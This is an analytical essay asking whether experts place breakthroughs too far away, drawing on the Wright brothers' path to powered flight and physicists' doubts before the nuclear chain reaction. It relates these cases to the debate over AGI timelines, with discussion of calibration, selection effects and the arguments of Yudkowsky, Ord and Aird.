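# Do experts underestimate how close a breakthrough is? The historical evidence and AI researchers' forecasts of AGI

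## The claim, and what evidence could test it

Experts often predict how far off a technology is, or say that nobody will ever build it. Some writers on forecasting and artificial intelligence think experts tend to place breakthroughs further away than they turn out to be, because they do not see how many of the ingredients already exist. A breakthrough here is the first working demonstration of a capability that people had sought but not achieved, such as a powered aircraft that carries a pilot. Its ingredients are the ideas, methods, materials, measurements and resources that it used. An ingredient is a missing piece for a given forecast if it did not yet exist at the time of that forecast.

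Much of the recent interest in the claim comes from the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. If AI researchers also underestimate how close breakthroughs are, their AGI forecasts are too late, and everyone who plans around those forecasts has less time than they think.

There is no accepted way to calculate when AGI will arrive. Researchers disagree about which pieces are missing, and even about whether any are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, concedes in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that nothing rules out either success within a year or large language models no longer improving much. Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers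 for a 2017 paper, they asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Although the two questions sound nearly the same, the answers were more than seventy years apart.

### Clarke, Yudkowsky and Ord

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected failed predictions in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds. The chapter "The Failure of Nerve" covers one kind, made by people who had all the relevant facts but did not see where they led. One of these people was the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the right figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration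 so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity. The rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published a better analysis years before.

The following chapter, "The Failure of Imagination", is about forecasters who reasoned well from what people knew at the time, but before anyone had discovered the decisive fact. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn what stars are made of. They later learned this with the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements by the light they give off or absorb.

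Clarke's first law, from the same chapter, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, but "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. The law is about whether something is possible, not how soon it will happen. Clarke also concluded from the physicist Ernest Rutherford's scorn for atomic power that the leading expert on a subject is not the best guide to its future, because too much knowledge can "clog the wheels of imagination".

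Clarke's own examples fit that moral badly. Campbell and several of the others he mocks for lack of nerve were astronomers making claims about aviation or rocketry, and the rocket specialists were right. Rutherford was a specialist, but nobody had yet discovered the fission of uranium. Supporting the modern claim requires cases of specialists who overlooked existing ingredients in their own field, whereas Clarke's best-known cases include outsiders who overlooked existing ingredients and a specialist for whom one was still missing.

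That modern claim owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). A fire alarm lets people leave a smoky room without fear of looking foolish, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, expects no comparable signal for AGI before AGI exists. He argues partly from history, writing that important technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up" to the public, to most scientists and even to scientists at the centre of the work. He cites Wilbur Wright, who recalled predicting in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi, who doubted in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was possible.

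Yudkowsky thinks a forecaster who says "fifty years" is reporting a state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do the thing", which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He does not conclude that "fifty years" really means two, since people also said that flight was decades away when it was. He adds that the best-informed group in the world determines when a breakthrough happens, while most forecasters have only average knowledge, so to them "the puzzle will look more incomplete than it looks on the edge".

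The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more guarded statement in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. He accepts that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it", because the scientists' track record is not good enough. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) quotes the passage.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

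The question covers at least four different claims, and writers often switch between them without saying so. In the table, a late forecast is one that placed an event later than it happened, and an early forecast is one that placed it sooner.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unreliability:** experts' forecasts of breakthroughs are unreliable | The dates and probabilities that experts state have little to do with what happens | Things that experts call near come sooner than things they call distant, and their probabilities match the frequencies |
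| **Lateness:** the forecasts are late more often than early | Late forecasts clearly outnumber early ones in a sample that nobody chose by outcome | Early forecasts are as common, or commoner |
| **Unrecognised ingredients:** the forecasts are late because experts overlook what already exists | Late forecasters left out ingredients they could have known about, and people who knew of them gave earlier dates | The breakthrough waited on a missing piece, or the forecasters knew of the ingredients and were late anyway |
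| **Specialist lateness:** specialists are later than outsiders about their own field | Specialists and outsiders answer the same question at the same time, and the specialists' dates are later and further from the truth | Outsiders are just as late, or later |

Any of these can be true while the next is false. MIRI defends unreliability without lateness: it puts Wright's fifty years beside fusion power, "twenty years away" for the past fifty years, and the early success of the Go program AlphaGo beside the slow arrival of self-driving cars. Forecasts could also be late on the whole for Comte's reason, because discoveries that nobody could have foreseen keep turning up. And Yudkowsky's argument about the leading edge tells against specialist lateness, since outsiders see even fewer of the pieces. (He does suspect AI engineers of judging the distance to AGI by how hard their daily work feels,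 which would be a specialist's mistake.)

Each claim calls for a different correction to AGI forecasts. If experts are merely unreliable, it makes sense to widen the range around their dates in both directions. Moving the dates earlier is justified only if experts tend to predict breakthroughs too late. If they fail to recognise ingredients that are already available, that is a reason to look at what exists before choosing a date. If specialists in particular predict too late, that is a reason to ask other people.

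Ord is a well-known critic of confident denials, but his own forecasts leave a lot of room for late arrival. In *Broad Timelines* (2026) he argues for taking a wide spread of dates seriously, and the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median forecast for "transformative AI" was 2038, meaning he gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to, and that at least double the pace of science and technology. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

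### Calibration and the selection effect

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance happen. Calibration describes a whole set of forecasts, so a single surprise is very weak evidence about it.

Suppose experts give each of 200 unbuilt technologies a 10% chance of arriving within five years. If 20 arrive in that time, the experts were perfectly calibrated, since 10% of 200 is 20.

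A writer collecting stories about inventions then finds 20 technologies that exist, each of which an expert had thought 90% likely not to exist yet. All 20 stories are true, and together they look like 20 bad forecasts. Nobody tells stories about the other 180 technologies, which experts also doubted and which did not appear. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing examples for how they turned out.

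Reading the 20 stories more closely will not reveal whether the experts were biased. For that one needs the number of arrivals out of all 200. If the technologies are independent of one another, chance spreads that number around 20 with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2,

so calibrated experts should see between 12 and 28 arrivals about 95% of the time. Thirty would be suspicious. Forty would mean that things to which the experts gave 10% were happening 20% of the time, and calibrated experts would meet a count that high less than once in 10,000 tries. They would have been placing technologies too far off. Eight arrivals would be evidence of the opposite fault. In all of these cases the writer could still fill a chapter with true stories of experts who doubted too much.

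But the arrivals are probably not independent, because a war or a fall in the price of computing can bring on many technologies at once. If each pair of arrivals has a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 4.2 to about 14, and 40 arrivals would no longer be strong evidence. This is a particular concern in AI, where one better model can succeed at dozens of separately forecast tasks in the same month.

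Many forecasts give a median year instead of a probability. If these forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their median years, so some forecasts will turn out to be too late. Scoring only the events that have already happened can exaggerate this. Suppose experts give median years from 2020 to 2060, and someone scores only the events that have happened by 2026. An event with a median year of 2050 will be included only if it happened decades early. The scored forecasts will therefore tend to be too late even if the experts were perfectly calibrated. Counting the events that have not happened yet corrects this bias.

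Calibration also doesn't measure whether experts can tell which technologies are close. The experts in the example got the overall rate right, but they gave the same 10% chance to the 20 technologies that were close and to the 180 that were not. That is very nearly the condition Yudkowsky describes, so good calibration alone would not refute him. To do that, experts would have to give noticeably higher chances, or nearer dates, to the technologies that do come soon.

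### Aird's objection and the replies

Aird applies the sampling argument to the actual cases, of which he counts four: Rutherford's remark, Fermi's, nuclear engineering more broadly, and the Wright brothers. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on this small set. Aird thinks each case is murkier than the usual telling. Fermi, for example, put his "remote possibility" at 10% when pressed. But Aird came to think that how the three writers found the cases was the more important problem. He guesses that they looked for forecasts that suited their point, or remembered the ones that did.

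If so, the evidence is only that people who wanted examples of expert error found four. Aird thinks this would be almost as likely if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time, so it hardly helps to decide between the two. Four cases drawn at random would be more informative. He wonders whether people's repeated use of the same stories is weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find, though he had not searched for others. He still largely accepts Ord and Yudkowsky's broader conclusions. A few real failures are enough to show that a technology may be possible even when an expert says it isn't.

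In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that even hand-picked examples are informative if they come from a small pool. If there have been only 100 important technologies, including aircraft and nuclear weapons, then at least 2% of them caught almost the whole world by surprise, however the examples were chosen. Kokotajlo thought both might belong in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10% for that group. Aird agreed but added that this applies to the most important technologies, not to technology forecasts in general.

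The strength of the reply depends on the size of the pool of important technologies from which the cases were drawn. Aird's four cases involve only two technologies. If each important technology had a 1% chance of catching experts out, a pool of 100 would contain two or more such surprises about a quarter of the time, so finding two would be only weak evidence of a higher rate. In a pool of 20, this would happen less than 2% of the time, so finding two would be strong evidence that the rate is above 1%. There is no agreed list of important technologies, and a technology may be considered important partly because it surprised people. Still, a minimum rate of even 2% is enough to support Ord's advice about not betting lives. It doesn't show that experts' forecasts tend to be too late, because it leaves out all the technologies they expected too soon.

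Another commenter defended small samples by pointing out that if you have no idea what a jelly baby weighs, knowing the weight of one taken at random from the packet helps a great deal. Aird agreed, but answered that he cared more about whether the sample was representative than about its size. Unlike the jelly baby, the Wright brothers were not picked at random. A third commenter questioned Aird's criticism, saying that a critic can always find some reason not to count an awkward forecast as serious, and that the flaws in these four forecasts are probably no worse than those in the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. The warning is fair, and critics can guard against this bias by deciding which forecasts count before looking at how they turned out.

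Kokotajlo suggested one way to get closer to that. The research group AI Impacts had compiled a list of technological advances that broke sharply with earlier trends, and someone could check how many had surprised experts at the time. AI Impacts chose the advances for the size of the jump, not because experts had said embarrassing things about them. Large jumps probably surprise people more than small ones, so the sample is still not neutral.

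Forecasts written down beforehand are even better evidence. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader settles by common sense. Yudkowsky tells the story to draw attention to the silence, but the answers are also useful because anyone could check two years later whether each feat had been achieved.

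## Powered flight, 1901 to 1903

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, at Kill Devil Hills on the coast of North Carolina. They made four flights that day, the first lasting 12 seconds and the last 59. Twenty-eight months earlier, they had left the same dunes after a bad season of gliding. By his own later account, Wilbur predicted then that people would not fly for fifty years, a prediction that Yudkowsky and Ord both cite.

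### What already existed

Much of what the brothers needed was available by the summer of 1901:

- Around 1800 the English baronet George Cayley gave up on flapping wings. In his designs a fixed wing provided the lift and other parts provided thrust and control, so inventors could work on each problem separately.
- The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand glides before he died in a crash in 1896. He also published tables of the lift that curved wings produce at different angles to the wind.
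- The American civil engineer Octave Chanute built a two-winged glider and braced it like a bridge truss, which made it both light and strong.
- Engine builders had cut the weight of steam engines from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years, and some petrol engines now weighed as little as 12½.

Chanute gave those engine figures in September 1901, when he introduced Wilbur to a meeting of engineers. In his lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Wilbur divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering, and said that the first two were "already to a certain extent solved". The inventor Hiram Maxim had built an 8,000-pound steam-driven machine that could lift itself off the ground, but he could not balance or steer it. Wilbur said that "the age of flying machines will have arrived" once somebody worked out balance and steering.

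He was right about the engine. He thought a 100-pound engine producing 6 horsepower would probably be enough, and several builders had already built engines that were lighter for their power. The brothers designed, built and first tested their 1903 engine in six weeks, and it produced 12 horsepower. They had allowed up to 200 pounds for it, or about 17 pounds per horsepower, so it may well have been heavier for its power than the engines Chanute had described two years earlier.

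### What the Wrights added

Balance and steering needed a new method. Lilienthal and Chanute balanced their gliders by shifting the pilot's body. This worked only on a small machine, because the pilot's weight stays the same while the force of the wind grows with the area of the wings. The Wrights instead twisted, or warped, the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and produced more lift.

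In 1901 the Wright brothers found that the side of the wing warped to a steeper angle sometimes dropped when it should have risen. As they explain in *The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of their own accounts, the steeper angle also added drag, which slowed that side, and it lost more lift from the lower speed than it gained from the angle. A fixed fin at the back made the machine dangerous. They solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, some against a wind of 36 miles an hour.

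The Wrights also needed a better propeller. They had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but after a century of ship propellers the engineers had only rules of thumb. So the brothers treated the propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, and after several months of argument they could calculate its shape from their own measurements of wings. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work. According to the Wrights, this was about a third more than Maxim or Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had achieved.

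Those wing measurements were the third addition. In the summer of 1901 the brothers did not have them, and relied on other people's figures.

### The lift calculation

Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and the Wrights thought that lack of practice was the main reason nobody had solved the problem. Their plan was to tether a large glider in a steady wind and let it carry a man like a kite, so that he could practise for hours. To find the size of the wings they used the standard equation of the time:

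Lift = k × area × speed² × lift coefficient

Here k is the force in pounds on a one-square-foot flat plate facing directly into air moving at one mile an hour. The lift coefficient is a wing's lift divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the air at the same speed. Engineers called k the Smeaton coefficient, after the eighteenth-century English engineer John Smeaton, and usually took it to be 0.005.

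The glider of 1901 had 308 square feet of wing. For a wing at 3° to the wind, Lilienthal's table gave a coefficient of 0.545. In a wind of 17 miles an hour the predicted lift was therefore

0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds,

which was just enough for the machine and its pilot, who together weighed 240. But in that wind, and at that angle, the glider could not even hold up its own 100 pounds. Wilbur put its lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount.

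From their own measurements the brothers later settled on a value for k of about 0.0033. The American space agency NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326. With 0.0033 the same calculation yields 160 pounds, so the accepted constant accounts for a large part of the shortfall but not all of it. Wilbur named other causes in the printed lecture. The instrument that measured the wind was reading nearly 15% too high, and Lilienthal's coefficient was nearly 50% larger than the one the brothers had since measured. Applying these corrections one after another gives:

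| Correction | Predicted lift |
|---|---|
| None | 243 pounds |
| k of 0.0033 instead of 0.005 | 160 pounds |
| Wind of 14.8 miles an hour instead of 17 | 121 pounds |
| Lift coefficient of 0.363 instead of 0.545 | 81 pounds |

The last figure is a third of the first, as Wilbur observed. The close match is partly luck, because his corrections were rough and the table leaves out a fourth cause, the loss of lift when one wing sits above another. NASA explains that Lilienthal's data were right for his own short, rounded wings but did not fit the Wrights' long, narrow ones.

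The high value of k had made flight look easier than it was before the trials, but it made flight look harder afterwards, because the brothers were judging their glider against a prediction that no wing of its size and shape could have met. If k had been the only error, the glider would have needed a wind of 21 miles an hour to carry a man, and a powered machine would have needed about a quarter more power than the old figures implied. Both were manageable. The glider itself was good. An error in k does not change the ratio of lift to drag, which determines how far a glider travels as it descends, because k multiplies both. Chanute assured the brothers that their results were better than anyone's before them, but the glider had produced only a third of the lift they expected, and they did not know which of their figures were wrong.

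A nearly correct value was already in circulation. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission writes that 0.005 had gone unquestioned for almost 150 years, but by NASA's account the published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. The partisan blog Truth in Aviation History (2014) credits Langley with finding 0.0033 before the Wrights did. In an October 1901 letter to Octave Chanute, Wilbur Wright discusses Chanute's remark that experimenters got 0.005 in natural wind and 0.003 in still air. So this ingredient existed in a sense, but nobody could tell the good figure from the bad ones. The brothers wrote that truth and error were "so intimately mixed as to be undistinguishable".

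They solved this by taking their own measurements. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. A balance inside it compared each small model wing with a flat plate in the same stream of air, so they did not need to know k or the wind speed. They tried more than two hundred shapes in a little over two months, and drew up full tables for nearly fifty of them. They designed the 1902 glider from these tables, and its flights confirmed the figures.

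### Wilbur Wright's "fifty years"

The remark comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when the Aéro-Club de France awarded him a gold medal. In the text at Aviation Quotations, he admits he told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years", and says the shock of being so wrong made him stop making predictions. Copies of the speech differ slightly, and Quotewise has "impotence as a prophet" where Aviation Quotations has "inability as a prophet".

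Wilbur also left a written account, which the web page *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes. He recalled that the brothers considered the 1901 experiments a failure and doubted that they would ever resume them. He predicted then that men would fly one day, but that "it would not be within our lifetime". He was 34, so his prediction amounts to close to fifty years. The page's title comes from Orville, who remembered Wilbur saying that man would not fly within a thousand years. Time prints the thousand years as something Wilbur said in 1901, without mentioning the other versions.

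All of these are recollections. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* Aird suggests three ways the 1908 story could mislead. Wilbur might have invented it to make the achievement sound more impressive, his memory might have changed over the years, or he might really have said it, but in frustration and not as a considered forecast. Aird adds that even a sincere prediction, made once and in private, reveals little about the forecasts that experts publish. One commenter objected that Aird was only speculating and had no evidence against Ord and Yudkowsky's reading of the story.

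Aird worked from the 1908 speech alone. The prediction was probably not made up, because Wilbur's written account and Orville's memory both include a gloomy prediction at the end of that season. The brothers disagreed only about the number, by a factor of twenty, so the figure of "fifty" is unreliable.

Aird's suggestion that Wilbur spoke out of frustration is better supported. In a lecture in September 1901, only weeks after the gloomy remark, Wilbur told engineers that wings and engines were largely solved and that one main difficulty remained. He revised the text before it was printed that December, so some of its confidence may come from his wind tunnel tests. Still, it is hard to believe that he thought in September that this difficulty would take until 1951 to solve. This fits Yudkowsky's view that "fifty years" expresses a state of mind, but it also means that the remark is poor evidence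 of what Wilbur would have said if asked for a careful estimate.

### Newcomb, Kelvin and the *New York Times*

Some published forecasts were more pessimistic than Wilbur's. In September 1901, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. This favors small machines, and Newcomb expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful one and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

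Newcomb's arithmetic is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine doubled in size needs only about 40% more speed to hold itself up. Men had also been gliding on wings for a decade. Newcomb wanted a metal that, in a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, or about half a pound per square foot. The Wrights' glider of that summer, made of wood, cloth and wire, weighed about a third of a pound per square foot, including its frame. Newcomb wanted the material itself to be stiff, whereas Chanute had made ordinary materials stiff by bracing them.

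Newcomb returned to the subject in an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, 56 days before the flight. In the version he included in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he considers it proved that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces could carry men long distances through the air. He estimated that a flat wing ten feet square would need a speed of up to a few hundred feet a second to bear a man. Orville's first flight, on much larger, curved wings, had an airspeed of a little over 45 feet a second. Newcomb also asked how a pilot could land, since a machine that stopped would fall like "a dead mass", but the brothers had been landing gliders unhurt since 1900. He discussed Langley, Maxim and Alexander Graham Bell but did not mention Lilienthal or Chanute in either article.

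The longest flight on 17 December covered 852 feet, too short to strictly refute a claim about long distances, but by 1905 the Wrights were flying for miles.

The remarks on flight attributed to Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the day, are harder to verify. Lists of bad predictions, such as Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, attribute to him an 1895 declaration that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. A forum user, Mr. Miskatonic, complained in *The Wright Flyer* that websites repeating Kelvin's remarks on flight give a source for only one of them, an 1896 letter declining to join the Aeronautical Society. In that letter, as quoted at Quotewise, Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Aird had the same problem with two quotations from a list of famous doubters that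 Yudkowsky had cited. He could confirm one, but found only websites repeating the other without a source.

The letter expresses disbelief but does not call flight impossible. Kelvin went further in a newspaper interview in April 1902, saying that no balloon or aeroplane would ever be practically successful and that no motive power could drive a balloon through the air. By then, the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had already won a prize, in 1901, for steering a petrol-driven balloon three and a half miles out and back in half an hour, according to Chanute's 1904 survey of flight, which Today in Science History reproduces.

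The best-known prediction appeared in a *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Langley's full-sized aeroplane had just crashed into the Potomac River on launch. The writer compared the work of inventors with the slow evolution of birds and estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. The estimate was partly a joke at Langley's expense, and the writer had no special knowledge of flight. After Langley failed again on 8 December, the paper urged him to stop wasting his time and money.

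Langley had good reason to expect success. In 1896 one of his uncrewed steam-driven models had flown about three-quarters of a mile, and he then built the full-sized machine for the United States government. The chapter *Samuel Pierpoint Langley* in an old history of aeronautics attributes his failures entirely to accidents at launch, but others dispute this. The Wrights thought he and Maxim had gone wrong by mounting expensive engines on wings nobody knew how to control.

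Chanute was hopeful but vague. When he introduced Wilbur's lecture, he said there was "some hope" that man would eventually fly, at least for limited purposes, once somebody solved the problem of stability. In private, he urged the discouraged brothers to continue because he thought that if they stopped, it would be a long time before anyone else got as far.

### Which claims the case supports

Newcomb is a good example of an expert who didn't recognise that the ingredients for a breakthrough already existed. He asked for materials and forces that nobody had, when wood, wire and petrol engines were enough, and he ignored the gliders that had already overcome some of his objections. Kelvin made a similar mistake in his remark about balloons.

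Wilbur's case is different. Few people knew more about the existing ingredients, and when he made his gloomy remark, he still lacked reliable wing data, a rudder that worked with the wing warping, and an efficient propeller. He overestimated how long these would take. The wing data took a little over two months, the rudder was ready by the end of the next season's gliding, and the propeller took several months of thought. Someone with a complete list of what existed in August 1901 would still have had to guess how quickly the Wrights could supply the rest.

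This case counts against the idea that specialists underestimate how close a breakthrough is. Langley and Chanute, who had worked on flight for years, expected it to come, and even Wilbur at his most pessimistic was closer to the truth than Newcomb, Kelvin or the *New York Times*. The comparison is rough, since nobody asked them all the same question, and the evidence here includes no dated forecast from Langley or Chanute.

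The Wrights' success is weak evidence that experts generally predict breakthroughs too late. The forecasts that put flight too far off are famous because the Wrights succeeded so soon afterwards, but other forecasts expected it too soon. The Wrights recalled that for a time between 1885 and 1900 there was "high hope that the age of flying was at hand". But Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, a French government machine failed, and Lilienthal and the English glider pilot Percy Pilcher died. Anyone who acted on that hope in 1890 would have waited thirteen years for powered flight.

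This case supports the claim that expert forecasts are unreliable, but it is only one example. In the late summer of 1901, Wilbur told his brother that flight would not come in his lifetime, yet he told the engineers that only one problem had to be solved first.

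## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In 1901 Wilbur Wright knew roughly which problem he had to solve to fly, but the physicists who doubted atomic energy in 1933 did not know what problems remained, because nobody had discovered the reaction that would supply it. The breakthrough came at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, when the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started, controlled and stopped the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In such a reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei.

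Yudkowsky and Ord both cite Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in 1933 and Fermi's doubts in 1939. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling from If Anyone Builds It, goes straight from the idea of a chain reaction in 1933 to the 1939 conversation with Fermi. In the years between, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium. Rutherford spoke before that discovery and Fermi after it, so their doubts should be considered separately.

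### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford had written in 1904 that atoms hold a great deal of energy, and he never doubted it. The difficulty was getting the energy out. In 1932 two discoveries at his Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge raised hopes of doing so. James Chadwick found the neutron, which has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Newspapers promised the end of manual labour.

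Each split lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles). But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus, according to *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists received the discovery (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters would have put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

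Rutherford said as much to the British Association on 11 September 1933, but accounts of his words differ. According to Badash and colleagues, he called it moonshine to expect atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the *Times* report, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, he said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. According to a 1939 biography, he added that "we are not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. The first version accurately describes the state of physics in 1933. Only the biography's version includes a forecast of the distant future, and that forecast was wrong.

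Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew. Europhysics News (2011) points out that his remark holds for a single reaction but not for a chain reaction. *Nature*'s report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), predicted that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". Physicists therefore already knew of one ingredient of a chain reaction, but they knew of no reaction that released more neutrons than it used up.

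Some physicists were more hopeful. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, thought that getting energy out of the atom was "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was closer than Rutherford to predicting the outcome, but he was wrong about the method, because better aim never made accelerators a source of power. Badash and colleagues find that all the optimists of the time hoped to improve processes they already knew.

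### Did Rutherford mean it?

The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, thinks Rutherford understood the possibilities well and followed a "quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he privately suggested to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's defence committee, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to national defence.

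But Rutherford was just as dismissive in private. He told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry, because if atoms could disintegrate in that way, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as this one. And in January 1936 he told a lecture audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. He is unlikely to have said this in public if he was trying to hide the route to a weapon. Badash and colleagues suggest, more simply, that he made the 1933 remark because wild speculation in the press annoyed him.

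Ord thinks the public could not rely on Rutherford's confident denial, whether or not he meant it. Aird replies in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that if Rutherford was hiding something, the lesson applies mainly to subjects where experts have a reason to play down a danger.

### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that it set him thinking as he walked, and that the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed the road at Southampton Row. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain the reaction.

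Ord writes in his main text that this happened the very next morning, but acknowledges in a footnote that there is some debate about the timing. Badash and colleagues describe a visit to the Cavendish at which Szilard proposed a chain reaction using charged particles. Rutherford, who knew how rarely such particles hit anything, was exasperated, and Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out. The historians think this may have turned Szilard towards neutrons. If so, he had the idea later than he remembered.

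Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The application described a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. It named uranium and thorium as elements heavy enough to release energy by breaking up. But he favoured beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements. None of the physicists he approached was interested, and one, Patrick Blackett, told him he might have better luck in Russia.

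The simplicity of Szilard's 1939 experiment is the best evidence in this case that experts overlooked what was within reach. He looked for neutrons from uranium using radium, beryllium and a particle detector, and the experiment took an afternoon. Physicists could probably have done something similar in 1934 if they had seen a reason to try it on uranium.

Ord calls Rutherford's forecast "partly self-defeating" because it provoked Szilard to look for a way around it. Aird thinks this makes the error less surprising, because the discovery was not about to happen anyway. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* replied that a denial that sets off what it denies is an excellent example of how unpredictable technology is. Aird and the commenter may both overstate the remark's influence. Szilard's patent was secret, and his searches failed. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had much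 the same idea by 1934, and John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook in 1939 that he had been considering it since 1932–35. The Berlin chemists who discovered fission were not looking for a chain reaction. Rutherford's remark probably mattered more after that discovery, because Szilard had by then spent five years thinking about what to do with a chain reaction.

### Einstein, Bohr and the undiscovered piece

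On 28 December 1934, reporters in Pittsburgh asked Albert Einstein about atomic energy. He said he felt "absolutely (or at least nearly) sure" that nobody would convert matter into energy for practical purposes, because it took so much energy to get any out. He compared the process to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds (Topper and Vincent, 2007, *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence*).

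Einstein's comparison fits an accelerator, where the experimenter must supply the energy for every shot, but not a chain reaction, where each hit sets off the next ones. Einstein first heard of that possibility from Szilard in the summer of 1939. Landau answered the same question more carefully in 1934. He saw no prospect with charged particles, but said that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons started and that released further neutrons, "one is all set". Landau knew no more about fission than Einstein did, but he stated the condition under which he would be wrong, and four years later chemists found a reaction that met it.

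The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a leading specialist, was even better placed to judge. In January 1936 he told the Royal Danish Academy, speaking of harnessing nuclear energy, that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". The first reactor started up less than seven years later.

Bohr did not know about fission, although it was already taking place in several laboratories. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found new radioactive substances, which they and others took for elements heavier than uranium. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that one of the products, which they had believed to be radium, was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about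 200 million electronvolts. Bohr exclaimed "Oh, what fools we have been!" when Frisch told him.

He was being hard on himself. Badash and colleagues note that physicists knew the masses of the elements well enough to calculate that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. But in forty years of experiments they had seen only small fragments come off, and nobody was prepared to believe that a nucleus could break in half. Even Szilard had stopped expecting a chain reaction. On 21 December 1938, after experiments with indium came to nothing, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. He cancelled the letter five weeks later.

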